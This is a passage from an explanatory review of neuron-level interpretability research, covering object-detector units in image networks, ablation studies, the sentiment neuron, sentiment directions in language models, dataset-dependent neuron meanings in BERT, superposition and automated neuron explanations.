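Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, asked how such units respond to all the other images. They recorded the responses of thousands of AlexNet units to the 721,536 training photographs that the network classified correctly. Their main example is unit 1199 in layer fc6.

Of the 60 images that activated this unit most strongly, 59 showed Monarch butterflies, a precision of 98 per cent, well above the cut-off of 75 per cent. But the dataset contained 1,241 Monarchs, so a threshold that let through only those 60 images would find only 59 of them, a recall of about 5 per cent. The rest of the Monarchs were spread over the unit's whole range. Their average activation was 39, compared with a maximum of 95, and 72 of them did not activate the unit at all.

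A lower threshold catches more Monarchs but also more of everything else. To choose one, Gale and colleagues maximised informedness:

informedness = recall − share of other images flagged.

The score is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags Monarchs and other images at the same rate. The unit's best score was 0.82. At the threshold that gave this score, over 99 per cent of the images that the unit flagged reportedly showed something other than a Monarch.

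They found the same pattern in other units. When no errors were allowed, the best unit was also a Monarch unit, but only 8 per cent of the Monarch images activated it more strongly than every non-Monarch image did. They also tested units in two later networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, that Zhou, Bau and colleagues had labelled as bus detectors in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017). In a set of 100,000 images with 300 buses, the 100 images that activated each unit most strongly included at most 58 buses. For several units, including one with the highest IoU in its network, they included no buses. Some of the apparent errors may have been correct, because each image had only one label and a street scene labelled as something else could contain a bus.

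Gale and colleagues used generated images of the kind Le and colleagues had used, and found little evidence of object detectors among the hidden units. They made 100 images for each of several thousand units and asked volunteers whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80 per cent of the volunteers saw one for 59 per cent of the output units, which the network's training had assigned to categories, but for only 3 to 4 per cent of the hidden units tested.

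### False alarms when the object is rare

Most of the 99 per cent figure comes from the rarity of Monarchs, which made up only one in 581 of the images. As with rare lies, even a good detector can have low precision when its target is so rare, so the figure alone does not show that the Monarch unit is useless.

| Detector | Monarchs flagged | Other images flagged | Share of flagged images that are wrong |
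|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1199, 60 strongest images | 59 (5%) | 1 | 2% |
| Unit 1199, best informedness (upper limit) | 1,169 (94%) | about 87,900 (12%) | 98.7% |
| Imaginary detector A | 1,179 (95%) | 7,203 (1%) | 86% |
| Imaginary detector B | 1,179 (95%) | 720 (0.1%) | 38% |

Detector A is wrong about 86 per cent of the images it flags, though most people would call it good. For most of its flagged images to be Monarchs, it would have to flag fewer than about one in 600 of the other images.

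The second row follows from Gale and colleagues' figures. The 72 Monarchs with zero activation fall below any useful threshold, so recall cannot exceed 1,169/1,241 = 0.94. With an informedness of 0.82, the unit flags at most 0.94 − 0.82 = 0.12 of the other images. At most 98.7 per cent of the flagged images are therefore wrong, slightly below the reported figure.

The paper also uses "false alarm rate" in two senses. It defines the term as the share of other images that a unit flags, which is at most 12 per cent here, but the 99 per cent is the share of the unit's flags that are wrong. The unit stayed at zero for about 83 per cent of all the images, so the 99 per cent does not mean that it responds to nearly everything.

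Informedness is a poor way to choose a threshold for a rare object. It weighs the share of Monarchs missed against the share of other images flagged, so missing one Monarch lowers it as much as 580 false alarms do, and the chosen threshold tends to be low. Gale and colleagues acknowledge that a higher threshold would reduce the false alarms. Their finding about recall with no errors doesn't depend on informedness, but that measure is very strict, since a single image of something else can ruin the score if it strongly activates the unit. A unit with a recall of 8 per cent by that measure could have a much higher recall if a few errors were allowed. However, the recall scores were still low when the team allowed 5 per cent of the flagged images to be wrong.

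Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 ways of scoring a neuron's label. A reliable score should fall when the label becomes too narrow or too broad, so they removed half of a concept's examples at random, or added as many wrong ones, and checked whether the score dropped. Judging a label only by the images that activate a neuron strongly, as the online workers did, failed completely on labels that were too broad. For example, if a neuron responds to all pets and nothing else, its strongest images all fit the label "animal" too.

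Balanced accuracy, which Cooney and colleagues used for lie detectors, also failed, whether the researchers treated the label or the activation as the truth. Informedness is the same measure on another scale, since balanced accuracy equals (1 + informedness) / 2. IoU passed both tests, as did the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The main cause of failure was that many concepts are rare. These results support Gale and colleagues' objection to the 60 images but also count against informedness. They support IoU as a measure, but not the cut-off of 0.04.

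Critics and defenders of object detectors draw different conclusions from similar results. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) present a unit in a scene classifier as an airplane detector. The network was never given airplane labels, but the unit separated airplanes from other objects in a new dataset with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 per cent. The Monarch unit in AlexNet, which the critics reject as a detector, scores higher on the same scale, at (1 + 0.82) / 2 = 91 per cent. However, AlexNet had the advantage of training on labelled Monarchs.

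### Removing selective units

A unit could respond selectively to an object without contributing much to the network's answers. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by ablation in three image classifiers. They measured each unit's selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its average activation for the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. A unit that averages 9 for one class and 1 for the rest scores 0.8. The researchers then ablated one unit at a time and measured how much the network's error grew.

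Morcos and colleagues found that selective units were no more important than others. The correlation between selectivity and importance was 0.095 in a network that recognised handwritten digits and −0.428 in one that sorted small photographs into ten categories. The negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and there was no relationship in later layers. They concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading and that such units might even harm performance.

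Gale and colleagues later pointed out a weakness in this measure of selectivity. A unit that responds to only one image in the dataset scores a perfect 1, because its average for every other class is zero. Removing such a unit would make little difference. This weakness can't fully explain the findings of Morcos and colleagues, who got similar results when they measured how much information a unit carries about all the classes. They also noted that they had tested selectivity for the classes the network was trained to name, not for features such as wheels or beds.

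Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that average accuracy hides large losses in individual classes. When they removed a unit that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, overall accuracy fell from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers an average over 365 classes by 23/365 = 0.06 points. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

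Picking the worst-hit of 365 classes will always turn up some large drops in accuracy by chance. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by ablating random directions and picking the worst-hit class in the same way, and they found smaller drops. The classes affected by ablating units also made sense, as with the beds. The reply confirmed Morcos and colleagues' finding for overall accuracy. In this network, ablating the more selective units lowered overall accuracy slightly less than ablating other units, but it lowered accuracy more on the class it affected most.

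Later results fit this division. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, again found that interpretable units were not critical to how well a network generalised. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some units mattered for most classes, some only for particular ones, and some not at all.

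Bau and colleagues' 2020 study gives the strongest evidence that networks use these units. They used training images to rank the 512 units in one layer of a scene classifier by their importance for recognising ski resorts, then measured how removing units affected accuracy on new images. The task was to tell ski resorts from all other scenes, and random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

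| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4 |
| The 4 most important | 64.0 |
| The 20 most important | 53.5 |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7 |

The four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing all 20 lowered accuracy over all the scenes only slightly, from 53.3 to 52.6 per cent. Removing the 20 units most important to a class left accuracy on that class at 53.0 per cent, averaged across the 365 classes.

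The team also tried this on networks that generate pictures. Switching off the 20 units most closely tied to trees removed about half of the tree pixels from church pictures, and the network filled in the walls that the trees had hidden. Switching on 20 door units added doors to buildings, but almost never to trees or the sky. The units affected the objects they were named after, though the rest of the picture determined whether and how an object appeared.

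### Partial selectivity

Gale and colleagues accept that ablating a selective unit tends to hurt performance on the matching class more than on others, but they don't think this makes the unit an object detector. They concede that the dispute is partly about words. One standard they consider reasonable requires a unit, at some threshold, to catch more than half of the examples of its object and to be right more often than wrong. Their figures for the Monarch unit cover only very high thresholds and one very low one, so it is unclear whether the unit meets this standard.

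The term "object detector" overstates the evidence. Some units respond much more to one kind of object than to others, and removing them harms the recognition of particular classes. But the Monarch unit missed some butterflies completely and responded to tens of thousands of other images. Recognition is also spread across units. The scene network had 15 units for buildings, and its recognition of ski resorts fell close to chance only when 20 units were removed. Superposition, the storing of more features than a layer has neurons, may be one reason why a unit responds to more than one concept.

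## The sentiment neuron

The best-known single neuron in a language model tracks whether a review is favourable. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) reported the neuron in a network trained only to predict the text of Amazon reviews.

### One unit among 4,096

The recurrent network read text one byte at a time (about one character in English). After each byte, it updated 4,096 numbers, one per unit, and used them to predict the next byte. It trained for a month on 82 million reviews, without labels for which were positive.

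Radford and colleagues then ran labelled reviews through the finished network, took the values of the units after the last byte, and trained a logistic regression classifier on those values. The classifier was 91.8 per cent accurate on single sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). The previous best was 90.2 per cent.

A detail of the classifier's training led them to the neuron. They had added a sparsity penalty to its loss,

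λ Σ |wᵢ|,

where wᵢ is the weight on unit i and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Every weight other than zero adds to the loss, so the classifier drops units that do not improve its predictions enough. The penalty helped when there were few labelled examples, which suggested that most units were irrelevant to sentiment. When Radford and colleagues looked at how much each unit contributed, one stood out. On full-length reviews from the film site IMDB, its values formed two separate clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative ones.

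A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30 per cent of the IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues inferred from this small difference that the single unit represents almost all of the model's information about sentiment. OpenAI's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), repeated the claim.

Radford and colleagues also tested whether the unit affects what the network writes by holding it at +1 or −1 while the network generated reviews. At +1 the samples were favourable ("Best hammock ever!"). At −1 they were mostly complaints about broken or badly fitting products, but some were mixed. One began "Great little item", then described how hard it was to attach to a crib. The researchers suggest that this praise may reflect the training data, which contained more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones.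 The samples show that the unit influences the output, but not how strongly, because they were not scored or compared with samples generated while holding other units fixed.

### What the small gain measures

Suppose a network has two units, A and B. A is 1 for most positive reviews and −1 for most negative ones, and B is always half of A. A threshold on either unit classifies 92 per cent of reviews correctly, and adding the other unit doesn't improve accuracy. The reasoning about the sentiment neuron would therefore imply that A holds all the information about sentiment, and also that B does.

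In the notation used earlier for information, with Z for the sentiment of a review,

I(Z; A, B) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; B | A).

The gain from adding B depends on the last term, which is what B reveals to someone who already knows A. If B is a copy of A, this term is zero, even though B alone carries as much information as A. The 0.58-point gain from 92.30 to 92.88 therefore shows that the other units add little to the sentiment neuron, though they may still carry information about sentiment themselves.

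The sparsity penalty can make one unit look more special than it is. Suppose units A and B carry the same signal, but B's is half as strong. To give a positive review a score of 4, the classifier can put a weight of 4 on A or a weight of 8 on B. The penalty is twice as large for the second option, so the classifier puts all the weight on A. It would therefore rely on one unit even if many others carried weaker copies of the same signal.

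The original inference can still be correct if taken literally, because one unit's value can hold nearly all of the information about sentiment even when other units hold it too. But it would be wrong to conclude that sentiment is stored only in that unit.

### Removing the unit

Donnelly and Roegiest tested the stronger reading in their 2019 paper *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*. Using the released network, they trained classifiers on all the units, on all except the sentiment neuron, and on the sentiment neuron alone. They used SST, IMDB, and two other sets of short reviews, one of films and one of products.

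| Accuracy (%) | SST | Short film reviews | Product reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the neuron lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 points, and accuracy on SST rose slightly. On every dataset, the other 4,095 units together did better than the sentiment neuron alone. The original comparison used IMDB, a favourable dataset on which the neuron alone was less than one point below the full set of units. On the short reviews, it was at least three points below.

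Donnelly and Roegiest then trained 1,000 classifiers, each on 100 randomly chosen units. Most were more accurate than the sentiment neuron alone. If the units were drawn from all 4,096, only about 24 of the 1,000 sets would have included the neuron, so its presence cannot explain why most of the classifiers did better.

This comparison shows that information about sentiment is widespread, but not that a typical unit is as informative as the sentiment neuron, because 100 weak signals can add up to a strong one. If 100 units each classified 60 per cent of reviews correctly and made independent errors, a majority vote among them would be right about 98 per cent of the time. Real units make correlated errors, so combining them helps less. Many units were poor predictors on their own, although Donnelly and Roegiest found some that rivalled the sentiment neuron.

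Their ablation was also limited because it removed the neuron from the classifier's inputs but not from the network as it read the text. In a recurrent network, one unit's value can affect all the others at the next byte, so the other units may have got some of their information from the sentiment neuron. Testing whether the network needs the neuron would require holding it at zero while the network reads, then measuring how well the other units predict sentiment or the next byte.

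The results therefore show that the network also stores sentiment outside the neuron, and that a classifier can work without it. They don't contradict the original observations that the neuron tracks sentiment and that fixing its value changes what the network writes. A strongly predictive unit also appeared when Donnelly and Roegiest trained the network again, as it had in an earlier reproduction by Nvidia. In both cases the sign was reversed, so high values went with negative reviews.

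### Reviews that end in "Wonderful"

Radford and colleagues had noticed that their method did relatively worse on long documents, and suspected that the units' final values depended mainly on the last few sentences. Donnelly and Roegiest tested this by adding "Wonderful" or "Terrible" to the end of each test review. They compared each unit's final value with its average over the whole review.

| Accuracy (%) | Unaltered | "Wonderful" added | "Terrible" added |
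|---|---|---|---|
| SST, final values | 91.76 | 52.17 | 72.16 |
| SST, averages | 88.03 | 89.13 | 89.02 |
| IMDB, final values | 92.28 | 91.16 | 90.69 |
| IMDB, final values, ten words added | 92.28 | 50.30 | 53.17 |

Adding one word was enough to bring the classifier close to chance on SST. On IMDB, where reviews are about ten times as long, it took ten words. The classifiers trained on averages hardly changed on SST, so the original sentiment was still readable from the network's activity, even if a review ending in ten repetitions of "Terrible" has arguably become more negative.

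These classifiers used all the units, so the weakness comes from reading the network at the end of the text, not from the sentiment neuron in particular. The test suggests that the final values reflect the sentiment of the most recent text more than that of the whole review. This fits Radford and colleagues' description of the neuron as a running estimate of local sentiment.

### From a neuron to a direction

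Most later language models are transformers, whose layers add their outputs to a running total. This total has no special coordinates, so there is less reason to expect a single sentiment neuron there. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues looked instead for a direction that represents sentiment in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023).

Researchers fitted a sentiment direction in five ways, using short templates filled with positive or negative words, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it". In the first layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the five results had pairwise cosines of 0.73 to 0.99. None had a cosine above 0.03 with a random direction. The weights were spread over many coordinates, so the direction did not reduce to one or a few neurons.

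The direction also responded to negation. In "Don't doubt it", the score at "doubt" was negative in the first layers of GPT-2 small and became positive in later layers. Across 27 such examples, between 78 and 100 per cent of the scores changed sign, depending on how the team fitted the direction.

To test whether models use the direction, the team paired positive and negative phrases from SST. They ran one phrase of each pair through Pythia-1.4b, an openly available model, and replaced that phrase's score along the direction with the other phrase's score. The table gives the share of predictions that this replacement reversed.

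| How the direction was fitted | Predictions reversed (%) |
|---|---|
| Trained to change the model's answers | 53.5 |
| Difference of means | 17.4 |
| Logistic regression | 16.8 |
| Two clusters, without labels | 14.8 |
| Random direction | 0.6 |

The researchers trained the first direction only on the templates, so its effect on real reviews is good evidence of a shared representation. But they optimised it to change answers. The directions fitted only to separate positive from negative words had much smaller effects, though still far larger than those of a random direction.

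In a further test, they ablated the direction at every token and layer of the larger Pythia-2.8b, using only SST reviews that the model had classified correctly. Accuracy fell from 100 to 62 per cent. Guessing would give 50, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, or 76 per cent. Ablating random directions changed accuracy by less than one point. The published version, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024), reports a fall to 57 per cent on IMDB. Unlike Donnelly and Roegiest's deletions, these ablations took place while the model was running, and the model had to answer by itself, so they are direct evidence that the model uses the direction.

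Sentiment was also stored at tokens other than emotional words. Ablating the direction only at commas lowered accuracy on SST to 82 per cent, a drop nearly half as large as that from ablating it everywhere. The model apparently gathers the sentiment of a phrase at the punctuation after it and uses it later.

### Retests of sentiment directions

Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, built a similar direction from about 450 short passages, roughly 50 for each of eight emotions and a neutral category. The direction was the top principal component of the nine categories' average activation vectors. Ablating it lowered accuracy on SST by 5.5 points in Llama-3-8B, 15.8 in Qwen3-1.7B and 37.2 in Qwen3-8B, while ablating random directions lowered it by less than one point.

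These figures come from a classifier, not from the models' own answers. Radwan trained the classifier on the intact activations and applied it after the ablation without retraining it. If it relied on the ablated direction, its accuracy would fall even if other directions carried the same information. In the example with units A and B, a classifier that uses only A fails when A is set to zero, although B still contains the answer. The steering results also suggest caution, because adding the direction during generation changed the sentiment of the output in Llama and Mistral models but not in Qwen or Gemma models, even though the largest loss from ablation was in a Qwen model.

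Removing random directions is also a weak control, because it usually removes much less of the activation vector. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, measured this in two small Qwen2.5 models. They removed the space spanned by eight emotion directions and tested the models' own classification of tweets as positive or negative. Accuracy fell by more than 9 points in both models, but by less than 1 point when they removed random spaces of the same dimension. However, the emotion space accounted for 4.66 and 8.10 per cent of the activations' squared length, and the random spaces for only 0.77 and 0.35 per cent.

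The team then scaled down the emotion removal until its changes were the same size as those from random removal. On tweets, it now lowered performance by only 2.39 and 1.10 points more than random removal did. On SST, the extra drop was about 0.6 points and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

This control may be too strict. Squared length grows with the square of the fraction removed, so reducing it from 4.66 to 0.77 means removing only about √(0.77/4.66) = 41 per cent of the emotion component in the smaller model, and about 21 per cent in the larger one. Most of the component remained, so we would expect a small loss even if the models relied on it. The specific role of emotion is probably smaller than the full removal suggests but larger than the scaled one suggests.

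Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, asked how much of the difference between positive and negative texts a single shared direction captures. They described 221 events with good and bad outcomes, in four tones and for four audiences, and compared the activations these texts produced in three models. The average difference for each set of tones or audiences pointed almost the same way as the shared direction, with median cosines of at least 0.95. But for individual pairs of texts, the shared direction accounted for only 17 to 30 per cent of the squared length of the difference.

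That is a large share for one direction among thousands, and some of the remainder may reflect differences in wording between the two texts in a pair rather than sentiment. But part of the remainder depended systematically on tone and audience. For example, adding the tone component to Llama's activations made its sentences more formal or more casual, and 98.7 per cent of the altered sentences kept the requested sentiment. A single direction therefore summarises well what positive texts have in common, but it leaves out much of how a model represents a particular positive text.

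### Emotion neurons and the appeal to redundancy

Some researchers have returned to individual neurons. In *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) selected the 1 per cent of neurons in two Llama 3.1 models whose activity was most concentrated on particular emotions. In the 8-billion-parameter model, this gave 1,070 to 1,882 neurons for each of six emotions. They then masked each group and asked the model to name the emotion in short dialogues.

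Masking the disgust neurons lowered accuracy on disgust from 96.11 to 37.22 per cent. But masking the happiness neurons left accuracy on happiness almost unchanged, and masking the anger neurons slightly raised accuracy on anger. In the 70-billion-parameter model, masking hardly changed accuracy on disgust but lowered accuracy on surprise from 93.17 to 73.83 per cent.

Lee and colleagues attribute the missing effects to redundancy, with other neurons compensating for the masked ones. They may be right, but the same result would occur if the happiness neurons responded to happy text and the model didn't use them. Researchers could test this by masking the happiness neurons together with the neurons thought to replace them. If redundancy is the explanation, accuracy on happiness should fall more than it does when they mask only the replacements.

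## Neurons whose apparent meaning changes with the dataset

Radford and colleagues found the sentiment neuron with the help of labelled reviews. Researchers name most neurons in an easier way that needs no labels. They run a large collection of texts through the network, sort the texts by how strongly each one activates the neuron, and look for something that the top ten or twenty have in common. Labelling image units from their 60 strongest images works the same way and leaves out all the weaker activations. In language models, researchers found that a neuron's apparent meaning can also depend on which texts they use.

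### Neuron 221

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through BERT. For each sentence, they stored the final-layer vector of a marker placed at the start, and treated each of the vector's 768 coordinates as a neuron. Researchers often use this vector as a summary of the sentence. The sentences that gave neuron 221 its highest values had a clear theme within each of three sources, but the theme differed between sources.

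| Source | Sentences | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | They ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | They begin with a date and report an event |
| Online novels | 198,085 | A character takes something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

The fourth source was a random sample of 203,736 sentences from Wikipedia. A researcher who used only the Quora questions could have called this a song neuron, and testing more Quora questions would not have exposed the mistake.

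To find out how common such patterns are, two annotators judged each set of ten sentences. Some sets contained the top sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, some the top sentences along a random direction, and some random sentences. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from but not whether the set was random. A pattern could be a shared subject, a shared phrase or a similarity of form, such as equal length.

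| Sets of ten sentences | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 20 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) |
| Top sentences along a random direction | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) |
| Random sentences | 4 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) |

The average neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources. The study was small, with only five to eight sets of neuron sentences from each source, but the contrast with random sentences was large.

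Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so finding a theme among a direction's top sentences is no evidence that the direction has a special role in the network. In AlexNet, by contrast, far fewer concepts had a detector after a random rotation. One reason may be that the BERT vectors come from the running total, which has no special coordinates. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked informally at two earlier layers and believe the effect occurs there too, but they did not test neurons immediately after a nonlinearity.

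### Why every dataset shows a pattern

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed three complementary explanations. One is that each dataset covers only a narrow part of the language. A linear classifier could identify with high accuracy which of the four datasets a sentence came from using only its vector, so the datasets occupy different regions of the space. The sentences furthest along a direction in one region may not resemble those furthest along it in another.

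Pooling the sources would not necessarily help. For every neuron, the researchers compared the range of the top ten activations between every pair of sources. The ranges overlapped in only 38 per cent of cases. In the rest, all ten top sentences from one source activated the neuron more than any sentence from the other. A pooled top ten would then leave out the weaker source entirely, and a reader would see only one of the two patterns.

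This explains why the patterns differ. To explain why patterns appear at all, the researchers point to BERT's tendency to place similar sentences close together. If the sentence furthest along a direction is about a song, its neighbours are probably about songs too, and several of them will also lie far along the direction. The top ten can then share a theme even if moving along the direction does not make songs more common in general. Consistent with this, when annotators had found a pattern, the distances between the top sentences were more like those between close neighbours than when they had found none.

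A few unusual sentences strengthen the effect. The 1 per cent of Quora questions that lay furthest from the others took up 48 per cent of the top-ten places. One of them, about a line in a Dr. Dre song, was in the top ten for 56 neurons. Several neurons seemed to respond to nested quotation marks, which also appear in the top questions for neuron 221. But unusual sentences were not the whole cause, because the patterns persisted after the researchers removed the most distant 10 per cent.

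The last explanation is that people see patterns that aren't there. One annotator recorded 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another recorded 40 in 25 sets.

### What held across all four sources

Some readings did carry over to other datasets. For each neuron, Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences of a source into five equal groups by activation, counted how often a given word appeared in each group, and checked whether the counts rose or fell steadily from the lowest group to the highest. Five counts can occur in 5! = 120 orders, two of which are steady, so a steady pattern would occur by chance 2/120 = 1.7 per cent of the time.

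Within a single source, between 23 and 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs were steady, but only 1.9 per cent were steady in all four. Although that figure is close to the chance rate for one source, it is strong evidence of a real effect because the changes also agreed in direction. In roughly 84 per cent of these cases, the word became more common in all four sources or less common in all four. If the directions were unrelated, the expected share would be 12.5 per cent, or 2 of the 16 possible combinations.

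A defender of single neurons can therefore say that some have a tendency that holds across different kinds of text. But top examples are a poor way to find these tendencies, because the words involved were mostly very common, such as "can", "is" and "are", and nobody would notice a gradual change in their frequency by reading ten sentences.

### Three features in two neurons

A polysemantic neuron, which responds to several different things, would produce the same confusion, because each dataset might contain only one of them. The leading explanation for these neurons has been superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic used small toy models to show how this can happen.

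Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent three features: song titles, dates, and people reaching into their pockets. It can give each feature a vector of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two vectors. The two neurons' activations for a feature are the cosine and sine of its vector's angle.

| Feature | Angle | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song title | 30° | 0.87 | 0.5 |
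| Date | 150° | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| Pocket | 270° | 0 | −1 |

The second neuron outputs 0.5 for song titles and 0.5 for dates. On a dataset with song titles but no dates, it is positive for every song title and nothing else, so it detects song titles with perfect precision and recall. On a dataset with dates but no song titles, it detects dates equally well. In both cases, testing it on new examples from the same dataset would confirm the wrong interpretation.

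The three features can still be told apart in this layer. A song title scores 1 along the song direction, and the other two features each score cos 120° = −0.5. Replacing negative scores with zero leaves 1 for song titles and 0 for the others, and the same works for the other two directions.

This fails when features occur together. A text with a song title and a date has the vector (0.87, 0.5) + (−0.87, 0.5) = (0, 1), which scores only 0.5 along each of their directions. A text with all three features has the vector (0, 0), the same as a text with none of them. Superposition therefore works well only if features rarely occur together.

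### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition makes some neurons polysemantic because there are more features than neurons, but a neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer of two neurons stores only two features, along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Neither direction lines up with a single neuron, so the first neuron outputs 0.71 for either feature and is polysemantic. But there are as many neurons as features and the two directions are at right angles, so each feature can be read exactly, even when both are present.

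A neuron can also seem polysemantic because nobody has recognised what its examples share. The standard example of a polysemantic neuron, in the 2014 image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata, who helped make the example famous in 2020, withdrew that reading in October 2026 and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for this network. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the new reading is that the neuron detects a pointed V shape common to both.

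The description also covers images outside the original two kinds. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron responds to V-shaped flames, fox faces and pool tables, but not to a snail's shell or a dobermann's face. Round shapes lower its activation. These extra images matter because it is easy to think of a description that covers two kinds of image after seeing them, and Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators showed how readily people find patterns.

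Cammarata also trained versions of the network that differed in size by a factor of 300. If superposition were the cause, smaller networks should mix more unrelated things. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general, while larger networks had neurons for particular kinds of car. Cammarata also changed the network's design to help deep layers learn, keeping the size and training data the same, and judged at least 99 per cent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. This is good evidence against superposition in this family of image networks, but it doesn't settle the question for language models, which have far more rare phrases to store.

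### Clean neurons and mixed ones

The best-known neurons with a broad but recognisable meaning are in CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. In 2021 Goh and colleagues reported a CLIP neuron that responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. They called such neurons multimodal because the same concept activated them as a picture and as text. They also qualified the names, noting that a neuron for Donald Trump also responded, though more weakly, to people who had worked closely with him. They described CLIP's highest layers as organising images into loose collections of related ideas, so the name "Spider-Man neuron" refers to the centre of such a collection.

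In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched for neurons more systematically. They started from more than 100 features, such as the language of a text or a person's occupation, and trained probes that could use only a few neurons at a time. A probe limited to one neuron finds the best single detector for the feature. They probed neurons directly after a nonlinearity in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

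The team looked for neurons that respond to a compound such as "social security" but not to "social" or "security" in other phrases. For each of 21 compounds, they found many that made this distinction almost perfectly. But when they ran much more text through the models, the same neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". The examples that activated it most strongly depended on how much text the researchers used. In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the top 20 examples contained part of a German word beginning with "Schönhe", which would have suggested another interpretation of the neuron.

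Gurnee and colleagues present these neurons as an example of superposition in a real language model, because several of them together identify a phrase that none identifies alone. Suppose three neurons each output 1 for "social security" and for a hundred other phrases, but no other phrase activates more than one of them. Their sum is 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for anything else. In Pythia, the sum of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from all the other word combinations the team observed. Interference is small in practice because only one phrase can end at any given token.

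Other neurons seemed to have a single, clear meaning. One responded to French text, one to code in the programming language Go, and one to US patent documents. The Go neuron responded to the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages that use it. For these neurons, the researchers recorded the activation at every token, which is much better evidence than a list of top examples.

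Ablating the French neuron in the smallest model, by fixing it at zero, raised the model's average prediction error on French text by 8 per cent and left other text nearly unaffected. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons instead of 12,000, ablating one such neuron raised the error by only 0.2 per cent, so a neuron can evidently be a clean detector and still have little effect on the output.

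Gurnee and colleagues do not claim to have proved that any neuron has a single meaning. The French neuron also responded to French names in English text, and many of the code neurons stopped activating inside comments. A neuron might also respond to something so rare that no sample contains it.

The choice of comparison texts also matters. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but titles made up less than half of its activations. Most of the rest were section headings, which rarely appear in a random sample of other text. Several neurons that seemed to respond to athletes in one sport turned out to respond to that sport in general, and the one for hockey players seemed to respond to Canada.

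### Explanations written by a language model

Nobody can read examples for every neuron in a large model, so in 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the work. For each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, they gave GPT-4 texts that strongly activated the neuron and had it write a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activation at each token of new text. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

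Most scores were low. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, report that only about 1,000 neurons, or 0.3 per cent, scored at least 0.8. They also object that a score depends on how well the second model guesses as well as on the explanation.

An explanation can correlate highly with a neuron's activations and still miss most of what the neuron responds to. Suppose that, in 1,000 tokens, a neuron outputs 10 once, at "Titanic", 1 at twenty words about other ships, and 0 at the rest. The explanation "the Titanic" predicts 10 at "Titanic" and 0 everywhere else. The correlation is about 0.91, although the explanation covers only one of the 21 tokens that activate the neuron. Strong activations affect the correlation most, and they are also the ones that GPT-4 read before writing the explanation.

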